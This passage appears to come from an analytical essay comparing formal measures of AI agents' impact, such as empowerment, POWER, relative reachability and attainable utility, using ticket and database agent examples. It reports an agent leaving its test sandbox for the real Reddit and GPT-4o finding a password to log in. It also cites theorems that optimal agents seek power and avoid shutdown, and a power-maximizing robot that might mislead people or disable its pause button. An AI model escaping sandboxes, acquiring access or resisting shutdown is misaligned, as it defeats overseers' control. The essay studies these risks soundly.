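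empowerment = the maximum of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; O) over all probabilities p(a₁, …, aₙ)

A₁ to Aₙ are n consecutive actions, and O is what the agent observes after the last one. Empowerment is 0 if the agent has no control over what it senses. It measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

They tested the idea on a simulated agent that moved around a grid with a signal source at its centre. They used an evolutionary algorithm to design sensors with up to 20 states that would maximize the agent's empowerment over four steps. When the agent started at the source, the best sensor gave it 4.32 bits of empowerment, which is log₂ 20, the maximum for 20 states. When it started far away, the best sensor gave it only 2.81 bits, equivalent to seven distinguishable outcomes. So empowerment, like efficacy, depends on where an agent operates.

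### A ticket agent and a database agent

Suppose a company has two agents. One can give a support ticket any of four labels, and anyone can change the label back. The other can leave a customer database alone or delete it, which would be permanent because the company has no backup. Both agents' commands always work, and each agent sees the result.

Without noise, empowerment is just the logarithm of the number of different observations that an agent can bring about, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out. Over one step:

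ticket agent: log₂ 4 = 2 bits

database agent: log₂ 2 = 1 bit

The ticket agent scores twice as high, although the worst it can do is mislabel a ticket. Empowerment depends on how many outcomes an agent can bring about and how reliably it can do so, but not on how much those outcomes matter or whether anyone can undo them.

The comparison gets worse when the agents have more time. Suppose each acts ten times and the measure counts every observation along the way, a variant Klyubin and colleagues allow. The ticket agent can produce 4¹⁰ different histories, or 20 bits. The database agent can delete the data at any of the ten steps or never, so it can produce only 11 histories, or about 3.5 bits. It has nothing left to control after the deletion, so the irreversibility that makes it dangerous also lowers its score. A company would care more about the options the agent can take away from everyone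 else, which other measures count directly.

Unreliable actions also lower the score by an amount that need not match the change in risk. If the delete command worked only half the time, a single attempt would destroy half as much data on average, but the database agent's one-step empowerment would fall by more than two-thirds, to 0.32 bits.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this mismatch between options and importance can be arbitrarily large for a human whose options depend on a robot assistant. In the paper's example, the robot can let the human operate seven switches that are irrelevant to the human's goals, or let the human pursue any of four goals. Over three steps, the switches give the human 9 bits of empowerment. The goals give only 3.7 bits, because the human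 can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or none, which makes 13 possible histories. A robot that maximized the human's empowerment would choose the switches, and the human would achieve none of their goals. Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

They designed that example to make empowerment fail, and empowerment does better in randomly generated environments. Across 1,000 of these, with 50 states each, they ranked the states by empowerment and by a score based on how likely the human was to reach each goal. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Empowerment is therefore some evidence of useful control when the environment wasn't designed to make the options worthless, but it is a poor substitute for examining the options themselves.

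### A scale from 0 to 1

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose a variable η, ranging from 0 to 1, which they attribute to the 2005 paper. An agent that can only observe would score close to 0. An agent with constrained impact would score below 0.33, one with intermediate impact from 0.33 up to 0.67, and one with comprehensive impact 0.67 or more.

The original measure is in bits and has no such scale. Agents in the grid experiments scored between 2.8 and 4.3 bits, and even the ticket agent, with 2 bits, would fall outside the proposed scale.

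One way to get a number between 0 and 1 is to divide by the most empowerment that an agent could have over one step with the same number of actions:

η = empowerment ÷ log₂(number of actions)

The ticket agent then scores 2 ÷ 2 = 1 and the database agent scores 1 ÷ 1 = 1, so both have comprehensive impact. Any agent scores 1 if each of its actions has a reliable and distinct result, even a program that can only turn a desk lamp on or off and see whether it is lit.

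A developer could also lower this score without making an agent safer. Suppose the database agent has nine commands, eight of which leave the data unchanged and produce the same observation. Its empowerment is still 1 bit, but its η is 1 ÷ log₂ 9 ≈ 0.32, which counts as constrained impact even though the agent can still delete the database. An agent whose only action is to wait has no score, because the formula divides 0 by log₂ 1, which is also 0.

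Other denominators also have problems. Dividing by the highest score in a group of agents would give the ticket agent 1 and the database agent 0.5, which keeps them in the wrong order. The scores would also change whenever a more empowered agent joined the group. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of states the environment could be in requires deciding what the environment includes. The database agent scores 1 if its environment has two states, intact and deleted, but almost 0 if every possible set of customer records counts as a separate state.

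The preprint gives no reason for placing the cuts at 0.33 and 0.67, which simply divide the scale into thirds. Because bits are logarithmic, a third of the scale does not correspond to a third of the outcomes. If the maximum is 10 bits, or 1,024 outcomes, the upper cut is at 6.7 bits, or about 104 outcomes. An agent that could produce only a tenth of the possible outcomes would then be classed as having comprehensive impact, a level meant for agents that approach full control.

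Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest empowerment only for the control half of efficacy. The type of environment is supposed to account for the importance of the outcomes. But an assessor would probably choose the same type of environment for an agent that acts on a support ticket and one that acts on a customer database, since both act directly on digital records.

### Effects the agent cannot see

Empowerment also leaves out any effect that the agent doesn't perceive. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a person can make a particular neuron fire. If the person never perceives the result, even indirectly, this ability adds nothing to their empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues deliberately defined the measure this way so that an agent could calculate it from its own sensors and actions, without an outside view of the world.

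Empowerment suits an agent trying to keep its own options open, but not a company trying to supervise one. If the database agent receives the same "request processed" message whether or not it deletes the data, and never sees the database again, its empowerment is 0, the same as that of an agent that can only observe. A screen confirming whether the data was deleted would raise its empowerment to 1 bit without changing what it can delete.

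The score also depends on how finely the assessor distinguishes observations. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore includes resolution in the definition, along with the time horizon. For the ticket agent, an assessor who records only the label counts four outcomes. If the agent can also add a note of up to 100 characters and the assessor counts each different note, there is an enormous number of outcomes, though most of them would make no difference to the customer.

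### Estimating empowerment from logs

Agents built on language models raise a practical problem, because they observe the world through text. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same position, but a program that counts distinct observations would treat them as different outcomes. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, built an estimator called EELMA to deal with this. It uses records of what agents saw and did, and works as follows:

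1. A pretrained language model converts each observation and action into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so that different descriptions of one state end up close together.
2. Small neural networks learn to pick out the observation that really came later from a batch that also contains observations from other runs. They do this once with only the current observation to go on, and once with the agent's action as well.
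3. EELMA subtracts the score for the real later observation without the action from the score with it, and averages the difference. A large difference means that the action had a lot of influence on what came next.

Song and colleagues compared the estimates with directly calculated values on text versions of the Tower of Hanoi and a grid puzzle with movable boxes. The rank correlations were between 0.80 and 0.94. When the researchers reworded the observations, direct counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 bits for EELMA.

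What EELMA estimates is not the 2005 measure, however. Song and colleagues call it effective empowerment:

effective empowerment = the average of I(action; later state | current state) over the states the agent encounters

In the formula for effective empowerment, the later state is a random number of steps ahead. The formula does not maximise over the action probabilities, but takes them from the agent's own behaviour. Suppose the database agent deletes the data once in every 1,000 opportunities. Its effective empowerment over one step is then about 0.011 bits, or 0 if it never deletes anything. Its original empowerment is 1 bit in both cases.

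*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a similar quantity "on-policy empowerment" and treats it as a lower bound on true empowerment, which is a property of the state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) write in *Empowerment – an Introduction* that even an agent that seeks empowerment doesn't usually choose actions with the probabilities that define it. A low effective score is therefore weak evidence that an agent has little power, since the agent may have power that it didn't use.

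### What the estimates track

Song and colleagues found that effective empowerment varied with the agent's design. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered it from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agent remember its last three steps, instead of none, raised it from roughly 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Larger Qwen2.5 models scored higher than smaller ones, but Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 showed no clear trend with size. Across these variations, agents with higher effective empowerment also tended to earn more reward.

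None of these changes gave an agent a new tool or permission, and the puzzles' rules and available moves stayed the same. The changes affected how well the agents used their moves, so effective empowerment is closer to model capability than to efficacy. Song and colleagues likewise present it as a proxy for an agent's general capability that doesn't require anyone to write test goals. They also found that effective empowerment fell further below the theoretical maximum as they added boxes or disks.

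The theory behind the proxy assumes that rewards are spread uniformly over the possible states, so no state is especially important. This assumption may be reasonable for puzzles with random goals, but it fails for the database, where one state is a disaster.

The results were weaker on realistic tasks. WebArena tests agents on copies of real websites. In three of its four domains, Song and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between effective empowerment and reward, each based on only four models. In the fourth, online shopping, they found no relationship, possibly because the tasks required reasoning about prices more than navigating the site. When they pooled all 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation was 0.39. On τ-bench, which tests agents that handle customer service with tools, it was 0.71 across six combinations. Neither pooled correlation would be statistically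 significant at the usual 5% level with so few points, but simpler measures, such as the variety of states an agent visited, did worse.

Some high empowerment scores resulted from failed actions. In τ-bench's retail tasks, smaller models invented many invalid tool calls and received many different error messages. They scored well because their actions influenced what they saw next, but those actions changed little except which error appeared.

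On WebArena's copy of Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment in 43 of 106 runs, mostly for the real Reddit, and its empowerment score was about as high as those of models that did better on the tasks. Song and colleagues say that leaving artificially inflated the score, which is right if the score is meant to predict task success. But an agent that gets out of its sandbox can reach more of the world, so the higher score is a useful warning to someone assessing efficacy. Still, loading a public page has almost no effect on anyone else, and the score would not distinguish it from an action that affected other people.

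The result most relevant to efficacy comes from a version of a shop's administration site that required the agent to log in. GPT-4o with a one-step memory found the username and password on another page and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. The instructions in the paper's appendix include that page's address, so finding the page may not have taken much initiative. Typing valid login details had an average score of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative score reflects estimator error, but the difference between the two scores was statistically significant. An overseer could use such jumps in the score to detect when an agent gains access, without listing every kind of access in advance.

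### Feedback, beliefs and preferences

In the 2005 formula, the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions without reacting to what happens along the way. A real agent reacts, so its actions and observations influence each other. If customers describe their problems and the ticket agent picks the matching labels, its actions and observations are closely related partly because the observations determine the actions.

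Abel and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, separate the two directions with directed information, which captures the influence of earlier events in one sequence on later events in another. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) gives their definitions, which in simplified form are:

empowerment = the maximum of I(actions → observations) over a set of agents

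plasticity = the maximum of I(observations → actions) over a set of environments

Plasticity is how much an agent's observations can shape what it does. Distinguishing it from influence is useful because efficacy covers both perceiving an environment and changing it. For example, a program that relabels tickets at random influences them without responding to anything, so an assessor could record some influence and no plasticity.

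The assessor must also state which agents the maximum covers. If the set contains every program that could run with the ticket agent's permissions, the result measures what those permissions make possible. If it contains a single agent, there is nothing to maximize over, and the result measures that agent's behaviour, much as effective empowerment does. A company could choose a set in between, such as the models it might realistically install. If the set is broad, the two agents still have 2 bits and 1 bit over one step.

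Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the effects the agent expects. They calculate subjective empowerment for a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze, with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. It can't leave an arm once it enters.

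The agent has 1 bit of empowerment at the start and 0 in an arm. At the start, left and right both offer an even chance of cheese or shock, so it has in effect two options, an arm or the cue. After it visits the cue, all three actions have different predictable results, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. Information has increased the agent's control without giving it any new actions. But someone who already knew where the cheese was would calculate 1.585 bits from the start. A score that relies on an agent's beliefs could therefore miss harm that the agent doesn't expect to cause, as when a database agent runs a deletion command that it believes is harmless.

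Wilson and colleagues also claim that empowerment indicates which controls will work on an agent. In their view, agents with no empowerment respond only to external constraints, such as physical barriers, while agents with maximum empowerment require governance that engages their preferences and norms. One small maze is very little evidence for this. The claim also fits the database agent badly. That agent has the maximum empowerment for its two actions, yet the company could stop it from deleting anything by withdrawing one permission.

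More usefully, Wilson and colleagues propose counting only the kinds of observation that the agent has preferences about. In a standard software version of the maze, observations combine position, reward and context in 24 ways. When all three kinds are counted, each action leads to different observations, so empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything.

To measure efficacy, an assessor could instead count only differences that matter to people. If nobody minds which label a ticket has, its four labels count as one outcome and the ticket agent scores 0 bits, while the database agent still scores 1 bit. This ranks the two agents correctly, but only because someone has first judged which outcomes matter, and empowerment was supposed to reduce the need for such judgements. The score would also not reflect the size of the harm, because a choice between two outcomes carries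 at most 1 bit, whether the agent can delete one customer's record or everybody's.

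## Measuring gained and lost options: power, reachability and attainable utility

Deleting the database is harmful mainly because nobody can use the data afterwards, and empowerment doesn't capture that loss. Three measures from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, come closer to capturing it. POWER averages how well an agent could pursue many different goals from its present position. Relative reachability and the attainable utility penalty compare what an agent can still achieve after an action with what it could achieve if it had done nothing instead.

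Researchers designed POWER to prove theorems about which behaviour is optimal, and the other measures to train agents to avoid side effects. They did not design any of these measures to grade deployed agents.

### States, rewards and values

All three measures treat the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The ticket agent's process has four states, one for each label, and the agent can move between any two in one step. The database agent's process has two states, intact and deleted. The agent can stay in the intact state or move to the deleted one, which it can never leave.

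A reward function R represents a goal by giving each state s a number R(s). For example, a reward of 1 for the intact state and 0 for the deleted state represents the goal of keeping the data. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two. The optimal value of a state is the most that an agent can expect to collect from there:

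V*(s) = the maximum expected value of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Here s₀ is the state s, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow it. If the goal is to keep the data, the intact state has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10, and the deleted state has a value of 0.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They average over a probability distribution D of reward functions:

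POWER(s) = [(1 − γ) ÷ γ] × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)] over reward functions R drawn from D

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot control. Multiplying by (1 − γ) ÷ γ turns the discounted total into an average per step, so it does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The ticket agent can move to whichever of the four labels has the highest reward and stay there, and the highest of four such numbers averages 4/5. The database agent can choose the better of two states, for an average reward of 2/3. So the ticket agent still has the higher POWER.

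But POWER also measures how much each agent loses by acting. Deletion leaves only one state, with an average reward of 1/2, so the agent's POWER falls by 1/6. Relabelling a ticket doesn't reduce POWER, because all four labels remain available. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. So when γ is close to 1, a change that can be reversed in one step has little effect on POWER.

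The paper's main theorem is that, in many environments where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends this to many decision-makers that don't act optimally. These theorems help predict whether an agent will try to gain power, but an efficacy score also has to measure how much the agent could change with the power it has.

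### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, count states instead of averaging over goals. An earlier approach penalized an agent if it could no longer get back to some baseline state. That penalty is at its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next hundred. Krakovna and colleagues average the loss over every state instead:

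relative reachability = (1 ÷ |S|) × Σ max[reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0]

|S| is the number of states, s is the state after the action, and b is the baseline, such as the state that would have resulted from doing nothing. The sum covers every state x. In the undiscounted version, reach(s, x) is the agent's best chance of ever getting from s to x. Taking the maximum with 0 means that the measure counts losses and ignores gains.

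If the database agent does nothing, it can still reach both states. If it deletes the data, it can reach only one, so the score is (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5. Relabelling a ticket scores 0 because the agent can still reach all four labels. A discounted version also penalizes delay. With a discount of 0.9 per step, relabelling scores 0.025, because the old label is now one step away, and deletion still scores 0.5.

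Measuring the fall in empowerment would also rank the two actions correctly, since deletion reduces the database agent's empowerment from 1 bit to 0. Krakovna and colleagues rejected this approach because an action can remove one option and add another. For example, an agent might take a plate of sushi off a conveyor belt and put a vase in its place. The agent's empowerment could stay the same even though the sushi is gone.

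### Attainable utility

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalize changes in how well the agent could pursue goals other than its own. The designer supplies N auxiliary reward functions for this purpose. Averaged over those functions, and written in terms of states, the penalty is:

change in attainable utility = (1 ÷ N) × Σ |Vᵢ*(s) − Vᵢ*(b)|

Vᵢ* is the optimal value under auxiliary reward function i, and s and b mean the same as before. During training, the designer multiplies the penalty by a number λ and subtracts the result from the task reward. A higher λ makes the agent more cautious.

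Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each later step on which the database is intact, and γ is 0.9. Doing nothing preserves a value of 10 and deletion leaves 0, so the change is 10. For relabelling a ticket it is 0. (The original paper compares actions instead of resulting states. If the agent receives the reward for the state in which it acts, it gets the first point either way, and deletion scores 9.)

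This reward favours the ticket agent because it concerns only the database. But with an auxiliary reward of 1 for each step on which the ticket keeps its old label, relabelling would score only 1, because the agent could restore the label a step later. A theorem in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) shows that if the agent can go back and forth between two states in one step, the attainable value of any reward between 0 and 1 differs by at most 1 between those states when γ is 0.9.

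The vertical bars in the formula mean that gains count as much as losses. *Conservative Agency* explains that gains matter because an agent that disables its off switch can pursue almost any goal better than before, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply. Counting gains would also help an efficacy assessor notice that an agent had acquired a password.

### The reversed ranking

The table gives each agent's score for relabelling a ticket or deleting the database. The rows use different scales, so scores can be compared only within a row.

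| Measure | Ticket agent | Database agent |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment over one step | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| POWER before acting | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Fall in POWER | 0 | 0.17 |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | 0 | 0.5 |
| Change in attainable utility, reward for an intact database | 0 | 10 |
| Change in attainable utility, average over random rewards | 0.33 | 1.83 |

Empowerment and POWER count the options an agent has before it acts, and the ticket agent has more. The other rows measure how much an action changes what is possible afterwards. The ranking reverses on these rows because the ticket agent can undo its action and the database agent cannot. This happens even when the auxiliary rewards are random and therefore contain no information about the value of customer data.

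The scores in the last four rows also depend on safeguards. If the database agent could restore the data from a backup in one step, deletion would score 0 on undiscounted relative reachability and 1 instead of 10 on the intact-database reward. The agent would still have permission to delete the data, so a list of its permissions might not show the improvement.

### Experiments in small worlds

The early tests, from 2018 to 2020, used simple games. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents on small grids with different penalties and baselines, averaging each combination over 20 runs. They scaled the results so that 0 meant the unsafe behaviour and 1 the best possible. In one grid, the shortest route to the goal irreversibly pushed a box into a corner. Agents with no penalty, or with the older reachability penalty, scored 0. Agents with the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took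 the longer route and scored close to 1.

The choice of baseline mattered as much as the choice of measure. In one grid, a customer at a sushi restaurant was about to eat a dish from a conveyor belt. When the baseline was the starting state, with the dish uneaten, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish away to prevent this irreversible event. In another grid, the agent earned its reward by saving a vase from falling off a belt. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, many versions of the agent saved the vase, collected the reward and put it back on the belt to break, because it would have broken without them. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems.

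In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues tested agents on five grids, each with a possible side effect such as bumping into a person or disabling an off switch. They used 30 random auxiliary rewards by default. The version of their attainable utility agent that planned with a perfect model of the grid avoided the side effect in all five. An ordinary learning agent failed in three, and an agent using relative reachability failed in two. The comparison with relative reachability doesn't show that attainable utility is the better measure, because the two agents also used different baselines. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five if it used their baseline and counted gains as well as losses.

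A harder test used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to fixed rules. The game has billions of states, while the earlier grids had dozens. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), the paper that introduced the game, said both measures needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments.

In the 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues rewarded agents for building or removing certain patterns and measured how much the agents disturbed green cells, which did not affect the reward. They created a single auxiliary reward by letting an agent explore at random for 100,000 steps and training a network to compress each view of the game into one number. They then used a million training steps to learn how well an agent could maximize that number, and used the result as the penalty for the rest of training. The comparison agent learned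 with PPO, a standard algorithm, without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the PPO agent's | Reward compared with the PPO agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easier version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

An agent with a cruder penalty for every changed cell caused fewer side effects than one using attainable utility on two of the four tasks, but it earned less reward on all four. It usually earned nothing when new cells appeared at random. The penalty was as large for moving a crate that the agent could move back as for destroying something permanently.

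These are good results for such an uninformative auxiliary reward, but they depended on the settings. In a separate set of runs on the easier building task, side effects fell only to just over half of the PPO agent's. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave worse results than using one, which surprised the researchers, and raising λ far enough made the agent stop moving. The researchers evaluated the agents mainly in the environments used for training. Most importantly, the experiments tested only whether a penalty improves an agent's behaviour, not whether the measure can rank agents by the damage they could do.

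### Language-model agents

Language-model agents rarely have a list of states or a learned value function, so researchers have borrowed parts of these ideas. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary values with scores from overseers, such as smaller language models, and report fewer violations in coding tasks and text-based games. This penalty is much easier to calculate, but an overseer can score an action on anything, including whether it follows coding conventions, so a large penalty does not necessarily mean that the action removed any options.

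Other work only distinguishes reversible from irreversible actions. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a developer label a tool as read-only or destructive. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that these labels are advisory, and cites POLAR, a 2026 system that blocks hard-to-reverse actions. Such a label would correctly separate the database agent from the ticket agent, but it would put deleting one draft in the same category as deleting every customer record.

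### Choosing states and rewards

The formal measures can also fail to capture the same distinction. Suppose an agent can delete a holiday photograph that has no copy. If the states are "exists" and "deleted", undiscounted relative reachability is 0.5. With an auxiliary reward of 1 for each step on which the photograph exists, the change in attainable utility is 10. These scores match those for the customer database because neither calculation gives customer data more weight.

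More detailed states don't necessarily help. Suppose the database has n records and the agent can delete each one separately. There are 2ⁿ possible states, one for every combination of surviving records. Deleting k records leaves 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of them reachable, so:

undiscounted relative reachability = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ

Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability to reflect the size of an irreversible change, but it barely does so when an agent deletes database records. Deleting one record scores 0.5, whether the database holds ten records or a million. In the larger database, deleting ten records scores 0.999, and deleting the other 999,990 adds less than 0.001.

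One suggestion is to give states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. Auxiliary rewards are a more direct solution. If the reward at each step is the share of records still intact, deleting one record in a million changes attainable value by 0.00001, and deleting them all changes it by 10. An assessor could also make the reward for customer data a thousand times larger than the reward for the photograph.

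This works but, as with empowerment, the assessor must first judge what matters. POWER requires the same judgement when the assessor chooses its distribution of reward functions. If every reward function in the distribution gave 1 to the deleted state and 0 to the intact one, an agent would have the maximum POWER of 1 after the deletion. The formulas are still useful because assessors have to state such judgements explicitly. Two assessors who disagree about a reward can ask the company how much the data is worth, when they might otherwise be stuck disagreeing about whether an agent's impact is "substantial".

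### Modelling the environment

An assessor also needs to know what would happen after each action. Krakovna and colleagues calculated reachability between all pairs of states, which they say isn't practical beyond small grids. A system with 20 on-off settings has 2²⁰ states, or about a million, and about a trillion pairs. Attainable utility doesn't require a calculation for every pair, but in SafeLife the agent took a million steps to learn the auxiliary values. A company can't let an agent repeatedly delete a live database to learn what deletion does. It would have to use a copy, which wouldn't include the customers who depend on the data.

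One reply is that an assessor can build a small model by hand, with a few important states, as in the two-state database. But the model may omit something. If its states record only whether the database is intact, an agent that publishes every customer's address scores 0 on all the measures of change. An assessor who thinks of this can fix it by adding a state for published data, since nobody can make the addresses private again.

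Doing nothing isn't always a harmless baseline either. Suppose the company's storage contract lapses tonight unless the database agent renews it. If the agent does nothing, the data disappears, so deleting the data an hour earlier hardly changes the score. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing would cause a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest a more sensible default, such as following the road, but admit that one is hard to define without reference to the task. For a company, the natural default might be the staff doing the job themselves.

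### Whose options

POWER, relative reachability and attainable utility all measure what the agent could achieve. Heitzig and Potham (2026) object in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that people's options may differ from the agent's. Suppose the database agent makes a private copy of the data before deleting the original. The agent can restore the database at any time, so undiscounted relative reachability is 0. But the staff can't get the data back unless the agent chooses to return it.

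Heitzig and Potham had already proposed a measure of human power in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). For each goal g that a person might have, they estimate p(g), the probability that the person would achieve it. The estimate allows for the person's habits, mistakes and limited information, and for what other people and the AI system are likely to do. Then:

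a person's power, in bits = log₂ Σ p(g)²

The sum covers every possible goal, and squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. For example, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit, while a person who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in total, has log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

Suppose a manager can use the database to produce any one of eight reports tonight, but without it could produce only the simplest. Her power is log₂ 8 = 3 bits before the deletion and log₂ 1 = 0 bits after it. If the agent has a private copy and would return it half the time, she can certainly produce the simplest report and has a 50% chance of being able to produce any other she wants. Her power is then log₂ (1 + 7 × ¼) ≈ 1.5 bits. This measure reflects her dependence on the agent, which relative reachability did not.

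Heitzig and Potham's method for combining people's power takes account of how many people an action affects. It starts by adding up a shortfall of 2^(−w) for each person, where w is the person's power in bits. When the manager loses the data, her shortfall rises from 1/8 to 1, an increase of 0.875. If a thousand people suffer the same loss, the total rises by 875. The method also protects people with few options. If one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain for another person who already had at least 1 bit can make up for it.

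The 2025 paper tested the measure as a goal for a robot in a small grid, where a locked door kept a human out of part of it. The robot did not know where the human wanted to go, and its only aim was to increase human power. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. One small grid is weak evidence for a general method, and the experiment did not test the measure as a score for assessing agents. The 2026 paper derives much of the measure from axioms, such as the rule that adding a goal nobody can reach should make no difference, but leaves further testing to a companion paper.

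Measuring human power also requires more modelling, because the assessor must predict what people would do as well as what the agent could do. The result doesn't show which goals matter either, since the manager would lose the same 3 bits if the eight reports were lunch menus.

A score for human power would not show how powerful the agent had become. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a robot that does research and shares its findings with a human, who can understand only some of them. The human gains power, but the robot may gain more. They also found that a robot with the goal of increasing human power might mislead people about one another's behaviour, or disable its own pause button if it considered itself helpful enough. An assessor would therefore need to measure the agent's options as well as people's.

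## Should a score describe what an agent could do or what it does?

An efficacy score can describe what an agent could do, as empowerment does, or what it has done, as effective empowerment does. For example, if the database agent never deletes anything, it has 1 bit of empowerment over one step but 0 bits of effective empowerment.

An assessor can score an agent's potential impact before any harm occurs. For example, the assessor can know the payments agent's $2 million limit on the agent's first day. But the score counts access the agent may never use, so a company may find that most of its agents score highly, as with ARC's Tier 3.

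A score for realized impact relies on observation, so it needs fewer guesses about what might happen. But it registers an impact only after it happens. Every new agent starts at zero, and an agent that makes one disastrous payment in ten years will look harmless in the records of the other nine.

Measuring realized impact also takes more than reading a log. According to *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005), the political philosopher Brian Barry defined power as the ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been, in the direction a person wants. He used "luck" for the chance of getting what you want without trying. If a program would have restarted by itself a second later, an agent that restarts it has changed almost nothing, even though the log records a successful action.

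### Having a power and exercising it

Political philosophers have had a similar dispute about people. Peter Morriss argued in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987) that power is an ability, and the sociologist Steven Lukes largely agrees. In *Power: A Radical View* (2005), Lukes defines having power as being able to make, receive or resist a change, and adds that a person may never use this ability. A judge who can impose a death sentence has more power than a judge who can't, even in a year when neither imposes one.

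Lukes describes two mistakes about power, which he takes from the philosopher Anthony Kenny. The "exercise fallacy" equates a power with its use. Political scientists committed it when they identified the powerful by counting who won observable disputes. The "vehicle fallacy" equates a power with whatever a person uses to exercise it, such as money or weapons. Lukes's counterexample is the Vietnam War, in which the United States had military superiority but lacked the power to get its way.

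An efficacy score based only on an agent's logs commits the exercise fallacy of equating power with its use. A score based only on permissions risks the vehicle fallacy of equating power with resources, since an agent may have permission to edit a database but run on a model that can't write a working command. Logs and permissions are still useful because, as Lukes says, exercise is evidence of power and resources are a clue to who has it.

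Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, defends measuring resources. He argues that the vehicle fallacy is not a fallacy if one measures resources relationally, just as the power of a sum of money depends on how much everyone else has. An assessor could likewise count an administrator account for less if two other administrators must approve each deletion. This is a good defence of permission ratings, but relational ratings are harder to produce, since the assessor must also examine everyone else's permissions, and they may not carry over to another company. Menge, in *The role of power in social explanation*, objects to resource-based theories of power because they don't identify a causal capacity that holds regardless of particular social conditions.

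Morriss also distinguished "ability" from "ableness". Ability is what someone can do across a range of standard conditions, and ableness is what they can do in the conditions that hold right now. Suppose a company locks its database every night from 2 a.m. to 3 a.m. to copy it. At 2:30 an agent with permission to delete the database has the ability to do so but not the ableness. A monitor that decides whether to allow a particular command needs to check ableness. An efficacy score that has to stay valid for months should describe ability, because a score based on ableness would fall to zero for an hour every night.

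A power can also have effects when nobody exercises it. Lukes and Haglund discuss Dowding's example of politicians who avoid acting against business interests in case business leaders intervene. Similarly, staff may claim less in expenses because an agent can reject their claims, even if it has never rejected one, so a count of rejections would not measure this effect.

Still, actions matter most for some purposes. Morriss pointed out that people praise and blame one another for what they do or fail to do, not for their powers. He thought power mattered to responsibility mainly as a way to deny it, as when a suspect shows that he could not have committed a crime. After an accident, an investigator therefore needs the record of what each agent did. The list of permissions helps to rule out agents that could not have caused the accident.

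### Evidence from 177,000 tools

The largest study of agents' tools combines evidence of access with evidence of use. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools that developers published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) between November 2024 and February 2026. Developers package these tools in MCP servers, small programs that each offer an agent one or more tools.

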